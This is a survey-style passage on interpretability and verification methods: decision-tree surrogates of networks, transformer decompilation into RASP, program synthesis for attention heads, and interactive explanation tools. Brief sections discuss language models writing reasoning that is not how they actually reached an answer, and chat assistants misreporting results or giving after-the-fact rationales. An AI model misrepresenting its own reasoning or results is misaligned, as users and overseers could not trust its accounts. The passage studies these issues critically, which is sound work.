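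A network with n ReLU units has 2^n combinations of units being on or off, and some are impossible. If the loan network had a third unit, ReLU(x2 − 3), it would have eight combinations, but two would require a debt both below 2 and above 3, which leaves six regions.

Having only two inputs also limits the number of regions. One layer of n units can divide a plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions, which is 56 for ten units. With ten or more inputs, all 1,024 combinations can occur, and an image has hundreds of inputs. Further layers make the problem worse because the inequality for a later unit is different in each region that the earlier units create.

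Forests have the same exponential worst case, but their trees often test the same conditions. In one three-tree forest for the iris data, every tree tests whether the petal width is below 1.65, and the diagram needs this test only once on any path. Schlüter and colleagues point out that two inequalities in a neural network have an effectively zero probability of coinciding, because they contain trained real numbers. Merging therefore saves much less for networks than it does for forests.

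In *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures*, some of the same researchers try to apply the method to handwritten digits. They consider only small changes to one image, but 784 pixels still produce too many regions, so they use principal component analysis to summarise each image in a few numbers. Sixteen numbers are enough to reconstruct a recognisable digit.

If the researchers analyse only images that these numbers can reconstruct, they may find a small change that fools the network, but they cannot prove that none exists, because most possible changes lie outside this set. If they instead build the summary into the network as its first step, or train a new network on the summaries, a proof covers every image but applies to the modified network rather than the original. The researchers accept this as long as the modified network is accurate enough, because they see no merit in a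 network beyond its accuracy. This is reasonable for a bank choosing its next model, but it doesn't help an applicant who was rejected using the old one.

### VIPER: training a tree to imitate a network

An approximate surrogate can be much smaller. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a network that plays a game or controls a machine. Both the tree and the network are policies, meaning rules that choose an action in each state.

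The simplest approach would be to record the network playing and train a tree on the recording. But the tree would make small mistakes, which would lead to states that the network never reached and that the recording doesn't cover. VIPER therefore repeats four steps:

1. Let the current tree play, and record the states it reaches. In the first round, the network plays instead.
2. Label each state with the action that the network would have taken.
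3. Add these examples to the earlier ones, and draw a training sample in which states where mistakes are costly appear more often.
4. Train a new tree on the sample.

After the last round, it keeps the tree that performed best. The weight of a state s in the third step is

V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a).

V(s) is the expected total reward if the network plays from s onwards. Q(s, a) is the expected total if the first action is a and the network plays after that. In the video game Pong, the difference between V(s) and Q(s, a) is close to zero while the ball is far away, because the network can correct any wrong move. It is large just before the ball reaches the paddle.

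Counting all mistakes equally can be badly misleading. Bastani and colleagues construct a task in which a policy that disagrees with the network in only one state earns no reward, while another that disagrees almost everywhere earns nearly the maximum. They also prove a limit on how much less reward a policy trained with VIPER's weights can earn than the network. The proof requires a kind of training algorithm that doesn't exist for decision trees, so the method is a heuristic when VIPER uses it.

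### What Bastani and colleagues proved about the trees

The trees below got perfect scores, and the researchers then checked them with standard solvers.

| Task | Tree size | Property checked | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | how far the state can change before the action does, at five states | under 3 seconds per state |
| Simplified Pong | 31 nodes | the paddle never misses the ball | under 5 seconds |
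| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 nodes | the pole stays up for the first ten steps | 1.5 seconds |
| Balancing a pole on a cart that stays in place | 3 nodes | the pole returns to upright after a small disturbance | 3.9 seconds |

For comparison, verifying a neural network trained on the same inputs took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the five Atari states and ran out of time after an hour on the fifth. The trees had an easier task than many networks do, because their inputs were positions and speeds instead of pixels. Both proofs about the pole also use simplified equations of motion. The tree for the last task imitated a conventional controller, because neither the original network nor its tree had the property. The tree for a harder task, controlling a simulated running robot, had 9,757 nodes and was not verified. It scored 4,014, against the network's 4,189.

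In simplified Pong, the tree had played perfectly in tests, but the solver's first check found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. Either adding one question at the top of the tree or making the paddle slightly longer fixed the problem, and in both cases the solver then proved that the tree never loses. Finding and correcting a single bad decision in a network would be much harder.

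### Later tree policies

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) turns trees into Python programs that experts can edit. Its method, INTERPRETER, can test the difference between two features, such as the horizontal distance between the player and the ball. An ordinary decision tree compares one feature at a time with a fixed number, so it would need a staircase of many small steps to approximate the loan network's boundary "income = debt + 1". INTERPRETER needs only one test. It would still need a staircase for "income = 2 × debt − 1", because it only uses unweighted differences.

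With 64 nodes, these programs matched or beat the original networks on six of eight Atari games. No tree came close without questions about differences. The programs also matched the networks on two simulated robots, but failed to control two others that hop or walk. Like VIPER's trees, the programs for the games use the positions of objects instead of pixels.

Kohler and colleagues also question the benefit of VIPER's weights, which count some mistakes more than others. With the weights, Bastani and colleagues needed 769 nodes for a perfect score in Pong, compared with 7,967 when they weighted all mistakes equally. In INTERPRETER, the weights made little difference for a given number of nodes. The two experiments used different networks and kinds of tree, so the weights may help only in some settings.

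### When a proof about a surrogate covers the model

In simplified Pong, the tree failed from a position where the original network did not, although Bastani and colleagues note that the network may fail from other positions. Their proof that the repaired tree never loses also does not cover the network. This isn't a problem for VIPER, because its purpose is to replace the network with the tree.

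What is proved about a surrogate may not hold for the model, which is a problem if the surrogate is only there to explain the model. Suppose a bank explains the loan network with the simpler rule "approve if income is at least debt + 1". If incomes and debts are spread evenly between 0 and 5, the rule agrees with the network for 96% of applicants. The rule trivially and provably approves everyone whose income exceeds their debt by at least 1, but the network refuses an applicant with an income of 4.5 and a debt of 3. The claim is false of the network for exactly the 4% of applicants on whom the two disagree.

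A proof about an approximate surrogate covers the original model only if the difference between the two has a known bound. The simpler rule uses h1 alone as its score. If no debt exceeds 2.2, h2 is at most 0.2, so the rule's score never differs from the network's by more than 0.2. A proof that the simpler score is at least 1.2 for some group of applicants then guarantees that the network approves them all. The ε-comparison of Schlüter and colleagues can supply such a bound, but only for networks small enough to split into regions. High agreement on test data does not provide a bound, because the surrogate and the network may still disagree on the cases that matter.

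### Automata for networks that read sequences

Counterexamples found in a stand-in are easier to transfer to the original model than proofs, because a single run of the original shows whether it fails too. Jansen and colleagues describe a method that uses this for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a memory of what came before. An ordinary verifier would need a separate copy of the network for every item in the sequence, which usually makes the problem too large. The method instead learns an automaton that imitates the network, and uses the property being checked to decide where to improve the automaton.

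Suppose a recurrent network reads an applicant's monthly payments, each "paid" or "missed", and the bank wants it never to approve anyone who has missed three in a row. The first automaton might have a single state and approve everybody. The program checks this automaton, finds that it violates the rule on the sequence "missed, missed, missed", and then runs the network on that sequence.

If the network approves the applicant, the property is false, and the bank has an example that it can replay. If the network refuses, the automaton was wrong, and the learning algorithm uses the sequence to refine it, perhaps by adding states that count missed payments. The check then starts again with an automaton that is more accurate where the property depends on it.

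Even if the automaton eventually satisfies the property, the network might not. For example, the network might approve a long sequence with three missed payments that the automaton refuses. More testing can make this less likely, but ruling it out requires a proof that the two agree on all relevant sequences.

### Logic programs and game strategies in 2026

Recent work also converts networks into logic programs layer by layer. In *xDNN(ASP)*, Trieu and Son (2026) train a decision tree to predict the training labels from the values in the last hidden layer. This gives conditions such as "unit 0 is at most −0.37". For each condition, they train another tree to predict, from the layer below, whether it holds, and they repeat this down to the inputs. They write the resulting rules in answer set programming, a form of logic programming that can also draw conclusions from the absence of evidence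 for a condition.

Trieu and Son's example is a network that has learned exclusive or, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The extracted program outputs 0 when a certain unit in the second layer is low. That unit is low when a unit in the first layer is either low or high, which corresponds to both inputs being 0 or both being 1. Unlike a tree trained only on inputs and outputs, the program contains a hypothesis about what the hidden units do. Trieu and Son did not test this hypothesis by changing the units' values.

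Trieu and Son tested their method on two artificial data sets with ten features each. When two features determined the answer, the best program was right 94% of the time and its network 96%. When three did, the best program reached 83% and its network 92%. A decision tree trained directly on the data reached 84% and 52%, so learning from the network helped considerably. However, what they call fidelity compares these accuracies and does not measure how often the program and the network agree.

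Judging from the program for the harder task, only a few of the network's 128 hidden units mattered. Trieu and Son trained a new network with 10 units, and it was just as accurate. This is weak evidence that the program had identified the important units, because another network with only 16 units had already done almost as well. The program also grows in proportion to the size of the network, and Trieu and Son acknowledge that it may be hard to read.

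Other researchers learn programs without starting from a trained network. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (Krishnan, Potts and colleagues, 2026) learns chess tactics as logical rules from 1,297 moves by beginners. The paper illustrates the format with a fork, a move after which one piece attacks two others. The rule is short because it uses predicates such as "attacks", which chess players already understand. When a strong chess program judged the results, the learned rules imitated beginners better than random moves did, though random moves are a low standard.

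In a second experiment, they trained a transformer on 50,000 programs to write new ones that steer an agent around a grid. It did about as well as an earlier method while trying far fewer programs. On one task it scored 0.66 after trying 28 programs, while the earlier method scored 0.61 after trying 11,708. On another task it scored 0.66 against the earlier method's 0.80.

These programs choose the moves themselves, so there is no separate model that they could describe inaccurately, and a proof about such a program applies directly to the player. It is not yet known whether people can learn from them, but Krishnan and colleagues plan to measure whether the strategies improve people's play.

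## Programs recovered from transformers

An automaton is a natural counterpart to a recurrent network because both read a sequence one item at a time. Transformers process the whole sequence in parallel and have no obvious counterpart. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) proposed one in *Thinking Like Transformers*: RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer. Other researchers have since used RASP and its variants to recover programs from trained transformers.

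### Attention heads and RASP

A transformer divides its input into tokens (words or parts of words) and stores a list of numbers for each position. Two kinds of component update these lists. For each position, an attention head assigns weights that add up to 1 to the positions it can draw on, then adds a weighted average of information from them. A feed-forward network, or MLP, updates each position's list separately.

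RASP describes an attention head with two operations. "Select" marks the pairs of positions that meet a condition, and "aggregate" averages the values at the marked positions. Elementwise operations, which combine values at the same position, correspond to the MLPs.

Suppose a bank wants to flag every month in which an applicant missed a payment for the second time in a row. A RASP program for this needs four lines:

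```
missed = 1 if tokens == "missed" else 0
before = select(indices, indices - 1, ==)
last   = aggregate(before, missed)
flag   = missed and last
```

For each month, the second line marks the previous month, and the third fetches the previous month's value. For the payments "missed, missed, paid, missed", the variable "missed" is 1, 1, 0, 1. "Last" is 0, 1, 1, 0, where the first value is the default of 0 because the first month has no predecessor. The flag is therefore 0, 1, 0, 0.

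A RASP program also shows how many layers and heads are enough for a task. For eight tasks, such as reversing or sorting a sequence, Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the size their program required. The best networks scored over 99.5% on seven tasks and 96% on the eighth, but their attention patterns fully matched the RASP program on only one. For sorting, networks with one layer fewer than the program needed did just as well, apparently by counting how often each symbol occurred. A RASP program therefore shows a way a transformer could do a task, which may not be the way a trained transformer does it.

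### Tracr, MIPS and Transformer Programs

The methods of 2026 build on three earlier projects. One of them, *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023), compiles RASP programs into the weights of a standard transformer. Researchers then know which algorithm the model runs, so they can check whether an interpretability tool finds it.

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a method that turns the weights of recurrent networks, rather than transformers, into code. MIPS trains as small a network as possible and groups its hidden states into clusters. In a network that added binary numbers, the states formed four tight clusters, one for each combination of output digit and carry. MIPS then tabulates how each input moves the network between clusters and looks for simple formulas that reproduce the table. It found a correct Python program for 32 of 62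 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 from examples, but failed on 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved.

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, restrict the transformer so that it can be translated mechanically into Python. Each head reads named variables, follows a learned yes-or-no rule, and writes its result to a new variable. The best programs got more than 99% of tokens right on five of seven algorithmic tasks, but only 76% when ranking symbols by frequency. A program for sorting had about 300 lines, and many of them were rules of thumb. For example, if one head's code found a 1, it raised the score for writing 1 near the start of the output.

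### A program that counted seven and answered six

Code is easier to check than a network, but it can still contain errors that ordinary tests miss. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained Transformer Programs on nine tasks and looked for such errors. One program was trained to label each item in a sequence with the number of times it occurred. It was right on the entire test sample, but when given seven copies of the number 4, it answered six at every position.

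The code showed that the program had counted seven correctly but could not output it, because its list of possible answers came from the training examples and stopped at six. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and trained five new models. All five were right on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven items drawn from six symbols, which is as good as a proof for inputs in this range.

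Reading the code worked less well for frequency ranking. The programs had over 2,000 lines and 96 learned components. Lee and colleagues could explain individual wrong answers but couldn't work out the whole algorithm. One of these programs also got 83% of tokens right but only 16% of complete answers, so token accuracy, the usual score, had made it look better than it was.

Converting a network into a program can also make it much less accurate. Partway through training on addition, when it could still mix several options at each choice, one network got 90.5% of complete answers right. The program extracted from it at that point got 14% right, so anyone reading the program would have been studying a different and much worse model.

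### The Discrete Transformer

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) builds on Transformer Programs with an architecture called the Discrete Transformer. In an ordinary transformer, every component adds its result to the same list of numbers, where the results overlap and are hard to separate. The Discrete Transformer instead stores each result as a single number in its own place on the list, and later components don't change it.

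The components are also simple. An attention head copies one number from one position. Each MLP is a tiny network that normally takes two numbers and returns one. The final output is a weighted sum of everything on the list.

Gradient descent cannot directly learn all-or-nothing choices, such as which position to copy from, so each choice begins as a weighted mixture of the options. A temperature setting controls how evenly the weights are spread. Lowering it from 10 to 0.1 during training gradually puts nearly all the weight on one option.

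Zhang and colleagues then extract a program in three steps:

1. For each head, they test two hypotheses against its recorded attention weights. The head may copy from a fixed distance back, or it may copy the largest or smallest value among the last few positions.
2. For each tiny network, they record inputs and outputs and run symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that reproduces them.
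3. They start from the output, drop terms with very small weights, and replace each remaining variable with its formula until only the original inputs are left.

In one task, the network must output 1 when exactly one of the last two bits is 1. Let x be the current bit and y the previous one, which an attention head fetches. Symbolic regression found the formula v = 3.57 · (x − 0.41) · (y − 0.41) − 0.61 for the tiny network, and the output was −0.56 · v + 0.17 · x + 0.17 · y. Substituting v into the output, multiplying out and rounding gives x + y − 2xy, which is 0 when the bits are equal and 1 when they differ.

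The extracted programs were right on every test input for 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. MIPS solved 21 of the same tasks. Of the four programs that failed, two were right on 98% and 99% of test inputs, the one for dividing by three on 67%, and one for a physics task on 2%. On five further tasks involving continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object, the extracted programs' typical error was below 0.01 in every case. MIPS can't handle these tasks because it needs a finite set of states.

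These rates apply to tasks that suit the method, since Zhang and colleagues left out MIPS benchmark tasks whose rules their formula search could not express, such as recognising palindromes. The networks were also small. The program for comparing two bits used two heads and one tiny network, all in a single layer. Since a head copies from only one position, tasks that combine information from many positions may need more layers as the sequence gets longer.

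Zhang and colleagues also tested whether changing the architecture would change the algorithm. To find the larger of two numbers x and y, the network normally computed y + ReLU(x − y). When they removed the tiny networks, an attention head learned to copy the larger number instead. Both versions solve the task, so nobody could tell from their correct answers which algorithm each one uses.

### Decompiling an ordinary transformer

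The Discrete Transformer cannot explain a model already trained in the usual way. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) translates ordinary transformers, built like GPT-2 but much smaller, into D-RASP, a version of RASP in which attention can weight positions unequally, as in a real transformer.

The translation separates the parts that the transformer adds together. In the first layer, the list of numbers at each position is the sum of a token part and a position part. A head compares two positions by multiplying their lists, so each comparison is a sum of four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. D-RASP gives each term its own "select". The information the head fetches also has a token part and a position part, and each becomes a variable. The next layer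 repeats this with all the variables so far, so the program grows exponentially with the number of layers.

One component gets in the way. Layer normalisation rescales each list according to how widely its numbers vary, so every part of the sum affects the scaling of all the others. Huang and colleagues replace it with a fixed scaling:

(x − x̄) / √(σ² + ε) · γ + β becomes (x − x̄) · γ′ + β.

Here x̄ and σ² are the mean and variance of the list x, and the other symbols are constants. Huang and colleagues prove that if the replacement makes no difference, one can use the transformer's weights to write a D-RASP program that computes exactly the same function. In practice the replacement is approximate, and they train γ′ to keep the outputs close to the original's.

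An exact program may still be far too long to read. The program for a transformer with four layers of four heads that finds the most frequent character in a string has 16,201,616 lines. The second stage therefore removes everything that makes little difference to the output. It attaches an adjustable gate to each part of the computation, then trains the gates to close as often as possible while keeping the outputs similar. Where it can, it also replaces the remaining tables of numbers with standard operations, such as "key equals query", which marks positions that hold matching values.

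The program for finding the most frequent character in a string was reduced to three lines. They compute each character's share of the string, use the shares as scores, and turn the scores into a prediction. The program recovered from a one-layer transformer for the same task was also reduced to three lines, from 56.

Another program copies a string in which no token occurs twice. It first records the preceding token at each position. If it is copying "c a d" and has just written "a", it finds the position where the recorded token is "a" and outputs the token there, "d". Researchers had already found attention heads that work this way in language models and called them induction heads.

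A program for checking brackets nested at most four deep shows how a transformer can count even though attention only computes averages. The program computes the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the marker that begins the input. The marker occurs once, so its share corresponds to a count of one. The program allows another opening bracket as long as the opening share minus the closing share is less than four times the marker's share.

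Huang and colleagues trained transformers with up to four layers and internal vectors of up to 256 numbers. The training inputs had up to about 50 tokens, and they tested whether the models also worked on inputs of up to 150. They considered decompilation successful if the simplified program matched the transformer on at least 90% of inputs. A match required the same prediction at every position that counted in training.

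| Tasks | Transformer also worked on longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Transformer failed on longer inputs | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 17 formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Huang and colleagues expected this pattern. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn* (2023) describes short RASP programs as easy for transformers to represent, and a related conjecture holds that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have such programs. Huang and colleagues consider the failures on the other models a finding about transformers rather than a fault in the method, since a model that relies on a mix of heuristics has no short program to recover. That is plausible for the six models that failed on longer inputs, but it doesn't explain why decompilation failed on five languages where the transformer did generalise. For one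 of those languages, the fixed scaling didn't replace layer normalisation well enough.

The successes are good evidence about the transformer's algorithm, because each program comes from its weights and is repeatedly checked against the transformer's outputs as it is simplified. But only the enormous first program can be exact, and only if the fixed scaling is exact. The three-line version is an approximation that may disagree with the transformer on up to one input in ten. Huang and colleagues don't expect short programs for whole language models, though they think such models may contain short programs for particular tasks.

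### Python for attention heads

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, explain language models one attention head at a time. They record a head's attention weights on simple children's stories and give a summary of the weights to another language model, usually Claude Sonnet 4, which writes a Python function that predicts the weights for a given sentence. They then show the model the sentences on which the function did best and worst, and it can revise the code once. Producing 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, cost about $150.

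To score a program, Hayes and colleagues compare its predicted weights Â with the real weights A:

overlap = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â),

where the sums run over all pairs of tokens. Suppose that a head gives 80% of its weight to the first word and 20% to the second, while the program gives everything to the first. The sum of the smaller values is 0.8 and that of the larger values is 1.2, so the overlap is 67%.

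They then chose the best-scoring program for each head from the whole collection, including programs written for other heads.

| Model | Attention heads | Mean overlap of the best program |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 144 | 69% |
| TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) | 704 | 74% |
| Llama-3B (3 billion parameters) | 672 | 79% |

An appendix to the paper gives lower means for the first two models, 61% and 67%. The fit was worse for BERT, the fourth model, whose heads can also attend to later words.

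Overlap shows only that a program imitates a head. To test whether the rest of the model can work with the imitation, Hayes and colleagues replaced the head's weights with the program's while the model ran. This resembles an interchange intervention, except that the new values come from a program instead of another input. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words that would leave the model as uncertain as it is. Replacing 25% of the heads, starting with those whose programs fitted best, raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. They could replace up to 30–40% of the heads without a significant loss on six question-answering benchmarks.

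The paper's own comparisons make these results less impressive. For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama, the best program had been written for a different head. The programs written for the heads themselves had mean overlaps of only 46% and 28%. So the language model usually supplied candidate patterns for a search to match to heads, rather than working out what a particular head does. The matched program can still describe a head well, but much of the fit comes from the search.

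Many of the matches are also easy. A large share of GPT-2's heads give most of their weight to the first token, whatever the sentence. A very short program captures this, and such heads often contribute little to the output, so deleting heads is a useful comparison. In TinyLlama, deleting heads raised perplexity about as little as replacing them with programs until about a quarter of the heads were affected, after which the programs did better. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, replacing heads with programs raised perplexity less than deleting them at every level tested. The question-answering benchmarks were less sensitive. In GPT-2, deletion and replacement had nearly the same effect on them until about half the heads had been deleted or replaced.

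The choice of program matters, however. When Hayes and colleagues replaced only 5–10% of heads with programs from the wrong category, perplexity rose by more than 1,000%. Even a head that the model can do without can cause serious damage if it fetches the wrong information. The good programs avoid this damage, but the stronger claim that a program does a head's work is supported only if replacing the head does less harm than deleting it.

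Even a perfect overlap would leave much of a head unexplained. The program predicts where the head draws information from, but the head's original weights still determine what information it takes and how that information is changed. The program also starts from the sentence and can use software that identifies parts of speech, while the head has only the numbers that earlier layers produced. A program that links verbs to their subjects may therefore predict the head's attention weights correctly without describing how the network recognises a subject.

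### Running a model's written reasoning

Language models can also write out their own solutions, which one can test by carrying them out. In *TRUE* (Yang, 2026), a model writes the steps that solve a problem, leaving out intermediate results and the final answer. A verifier, consisting of a second language model and tools such as a calculator, receives only the steps, not the problem. If it reaches the correct answer, Yang counts the steps as a trustworthy explanation.

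Yang tested GPT-4o-mini on 200 problems from each of six benchmarks, using four ways of prompting it to reason. The table gives the share of the model's correct answers that the verifier reproduced from the steps, averaged over the four prompts.

| Benchmark | Kind of problem | Correct answers reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | school arithmetic in words | 98.1% |
| MATH | harder mathematics | 95.4% |
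| CRUXEval | predicting what code does | 94.9% |
| MMLU | knowledge of many subjects | 85.8% |
| BBH | logic and other varied reasoning | 68.2% |
| HotpotQA | questions that combine several facts | 38.5% |

The figure for HotpotQA is low because the verifier can't carry out steps such as "find the director of the film, then find where that person was born" without the facts, even though the steps are a sensible plan. For arithmetic, the steps can contain all the information needed to carry them out.

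The prompt also affected how many correct answers the verifier could reproduce. On BBH, ordinary step-by-step reasoning and a prompt that asked for a plan first gave similar accuracy, 71.5% and 70%, but the verifier reproduced 95.8% of the correct answers with step-by-step reasoning and 45.7% with the plan-first prompt. Yang concludes that plan-first reasoning is less faithful. But the plans may have left out details that the verifier needed, which would make them incomplete without making them false.

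### Why a solution that runs may not be the model's own

Yang presents the test as an audit of faithfulness, but it measures whether the steps are enough to reach the correct answer. A model could recall an answer, or find it by a shortcut, and then write out a textbook solution that would run perfectly. The 98.1% figure is therefore compatible with other evidence that written reasoning can be an unreliable record of how a model reached its answer.

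For example, a language model asked for 17 + 25 can write "add the units, carry the one, add the tens", and the verifier will get 42 by following these steps even if the model added in some other way. Mueller and colleagues left this possibility open for Gemma-2.

When a model answers wrongly, Yang's test can reject an accurate explanation and accept an inaccurate one. If a model fails to carry and answers 32, running an accurate account of its calculation would also give 32. The test would reject that account because 32 is incorrect, and accept steps that carry properly and give 42. On GSM8K, the verifier reached the correct answer from the steps in about 10% of the few cases that GPT-4o-mini had got wrong. The test counts these explanations as trustworthy, although they cannot be a complete account of how the model reached its answer.

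Testing a network on more problems would not settle which algorithm it uses, because different algorithms can give the same output on every input. For two bits, the formula x + y − 2xy and the instruction "output 1 if the bits differ" always give the same result, but only the formula involves multiplication. Finding out whether a network multiplies requires examining its weights or changing its internal values.

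## Explanation by question, answer and correction

Counterfactuals, sufficient reasons, diagrams and programs are fixed once produced, so a reader who still has a question has to find another method that answers it. Interactive explanations let the reader ask the question directly, and some also let the reader correct the model.

Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, define explainability as a process in which people use what they already know to reason about information from a model and reach an understanding. Two readers may therefore need different explanations of the same refusal. A may not know that debt above 2 counts double, while a loan officer who knows this may only want to check A's figures. Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020), in *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis*, add that any single method shows only one side of a complicated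 model. They describe model analysis as a sequence in which each answer leads to the next question. For example, an attribution shows A that debt mattered, and A then wants to know how much less debt would have been enough.

Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, argue that the unit of explanation is the whole exchange rather than any one statement in it. In one of their scenarios, a student gets the same kind of algebra problem wrong three times, and a tutoring program gives her the same correct explanation each time. She can do the arithmetic but misreads which term to isolate first. A human tutor would have asked her what she was thinking. The scenario is an illustration, not an experiment, but it shows how a true and clear explanation can fail because it doesn't address what the reader misunderstands. User studies are needed to test whether a conversation with software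 identifies that misunderstanding.

### What-if panels

The simplest interactive tool is a what-if panel. It displays one case with a control for each feature. When the user moves a control, the software reruns the model and shows the new output. When A drags the debt from 2.5 to 2, the refusal becomes an approval. Each answer comes from running the network itself, so it involves no approximation.

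Many panels also draw an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which shows how the output for one case changes as one feature varies. With A's income fixed at 3, the score falls by 1 for each unit of debt up to 2, by 2 between 2 and 3, and by 1 again after that. The curve reaches the approval threshold at a debt of 2. A can see this from the curve, whereas the gradient gave only the slope at one point.

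The What-If Tool is a panel for engineers who want to examine a model with little coding. Baniecki and colleagues consider its interface a barrier for non-technical users. Their tool, modelStudio, computes many explanations in advance and puts them on one interactive web page. With either tool, users still have to work out which chart answers their question.

### TalkToModel

Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, let users type their questions instead. Their system handles each question in four steps:

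1. Parse the question. A language model translates it into a command in a small formal language, which has operations for selecting cases, changing a feature, making a prediction, finding counterfactuals and so on.
2. Run the command on the model and the data.
3. Phrase the result by filling in a template written in advance.
4. Keep the context. Two special operations look up the last selection and the last analysis, so that the user can ask about "them" or say "what if it were ten instead?"

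A's conversation about the loan might begin like this:

| What A wants to know | Command | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Why the network refused | select A; explain | debt matters more than income |
| Whether 0.5 less debt would help | same selection; lower debt by 0.5; predict | approval |
| What an income of 3.5 would do | same selection; set income to 3.5; predict | refusal |

The third result is correct for A's actual debt of 2.5. But A may have meant an income of 3.5 together with the lower debt, which the network would approve. The network computes both answers correctly, so the outcome depends only on how the system interprets the question.

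Parsing is therefore the weak point. Slack and colleagues trained the parser on tens of thousands of automatically generated pairs of questions and commands. As the parser writes a command, the software blocks any word that would break the grammar, so every command runs, but it may not be the command the user intended. On three sets of test questions, the best parser produced exactly the intended command 64%, 66% and 77% of the time. For combinations of operations not in its training data, it did so between 24% and 51% of the time. The replies restate the command, for example "on data with age greater than 30", so an attentive user can notice a mistake.

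The answers also differ in reliability. The answer to a what-if question is an exact output of the model, while the answer to a "why" question is an attribution, which depends on the choice of reference points and neighbourhoods. TalkToModel computes several attributions with LIME and SHAP, perturbs the features that each ranks highest, and reports the attribution whose top features change the prediction most.

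In a test of TalkToModel, 45 health workers and 13 people with graduate-level training in machine learning answered questions about a diabetes model, using TalkToModel for half the questions and a point-and-click dashboard for the other half. The health workers answered about 79% of all questions correctly with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. Across both groups, the median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard. Most questions asked for facts that either tool could display, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient. The study is good evidence that people found answers more easily with TalkToModel, but it did not test whether they understood the model better afterwards.

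### When a language model words the answer

Templates make TalkToModel reliable but rigid. In *SIMXAI*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar system, InterroLang, which can ask for clarification and handles models that process text. They criticise both systems for needing new training data and rules for every new setting. Their own system, SimXAI, replaces the parser, the context rules and the templates with a single language model, which chooses one of 11 functions, takes the details from the conversation, and writes the reply after receiving the result.

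SimXAI chose the right function for 86% of single questions, and for 92.5% and 96% of the questions in two sets of longer conversations. But a language model that words the reply can still misreport the result. In tests on two sets of questions, the function's output fully supported 93.6% and 91.5% of SimXAI's replies. SimXAI can also classify a question as needing no function and answer it from general knowledge.

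*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) describes a stricter design, the Explainability Assistant. Its language model writes a list of functions to run and a short description of what it is about to do, but never receives the results. The software runs the functions and displays their output through templates. This keeps patient records away from the company that runs the language model and prevents the language model from misstating a number, but it also means the language model can't interpret the results for the user. One participant observed that the assistant tended to return a ranked table when asked for the single most important factor.

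A general chatbot with no access to the loan network could also tell A that the debt was too high for the income. It might be right, but its answer would not be based on the network's computation. Mathur and Desai describe a travel assistant that recommends a destination to a man named David. When he asks why, it says that it chose family-friendly parks because he had mentioned travelling with a child. David can't tell whether that was the real reason or whether the assistant put it together afterwards from things he had said. With TalkToModel, he could repeat the request without mentioning the child and see whether the recommendation changed.

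### A tip that fails for a friend

Even an answer taken directly from the model can mislead someone who applies it too widely. For example, A has learned that reducing debt by 0.5 leads to approval, and tells this to a friend who also has an income of 3 but has a debt of 3.5.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A after the cut | 3 | 2 | 1 | approved |
| Friend before the cut | 3 | 3.5 | −1.5 | refused |
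| Friend after the same cut | 3 | 3 | −1 | refused |
| Friend after a cut of 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | approved |

The explanation was true only of A. If A had passed on the target debt of 2 instead of the size of the cut, the advice would have worked for this friend, because A and the friend have the same income. It would not have worked for someone with an income of 2.5, who needs a debt of 1.5 or less.

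*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) studied mistakes of this kind, first by interviewing nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The participants saw an attribution, a counterfactual and a set of ICE curves for one applicant, and tried to answer the same four questions from each. No single explanation could answer all four, but participants rarely noticed when an explanation could not answer a question. Seven assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important ones. All nine judged a feature's importance by the shape of its ICE curve and assumed that one applicant's curves held for other applicants.

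More explanations did not reliably correct these mistakes. When participants saw all three explanations together, they tended to rely on the one they preferred and treat the others as confirmation. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did not reliably help either, because it never said why the first explanation could not answer the question.

The Explanation Navigator is a chatbot that adds this step. It works out what the user wants to know and compares this with a prepared description of what the current explanation can support. If the explanation can't answer the question, the chatbot explains why and provides one that can. If A asked whether the same cut would work for the friend, the chatbot should reply that the counterfactual was computed only for A's figures, and compute a new one for the friend.

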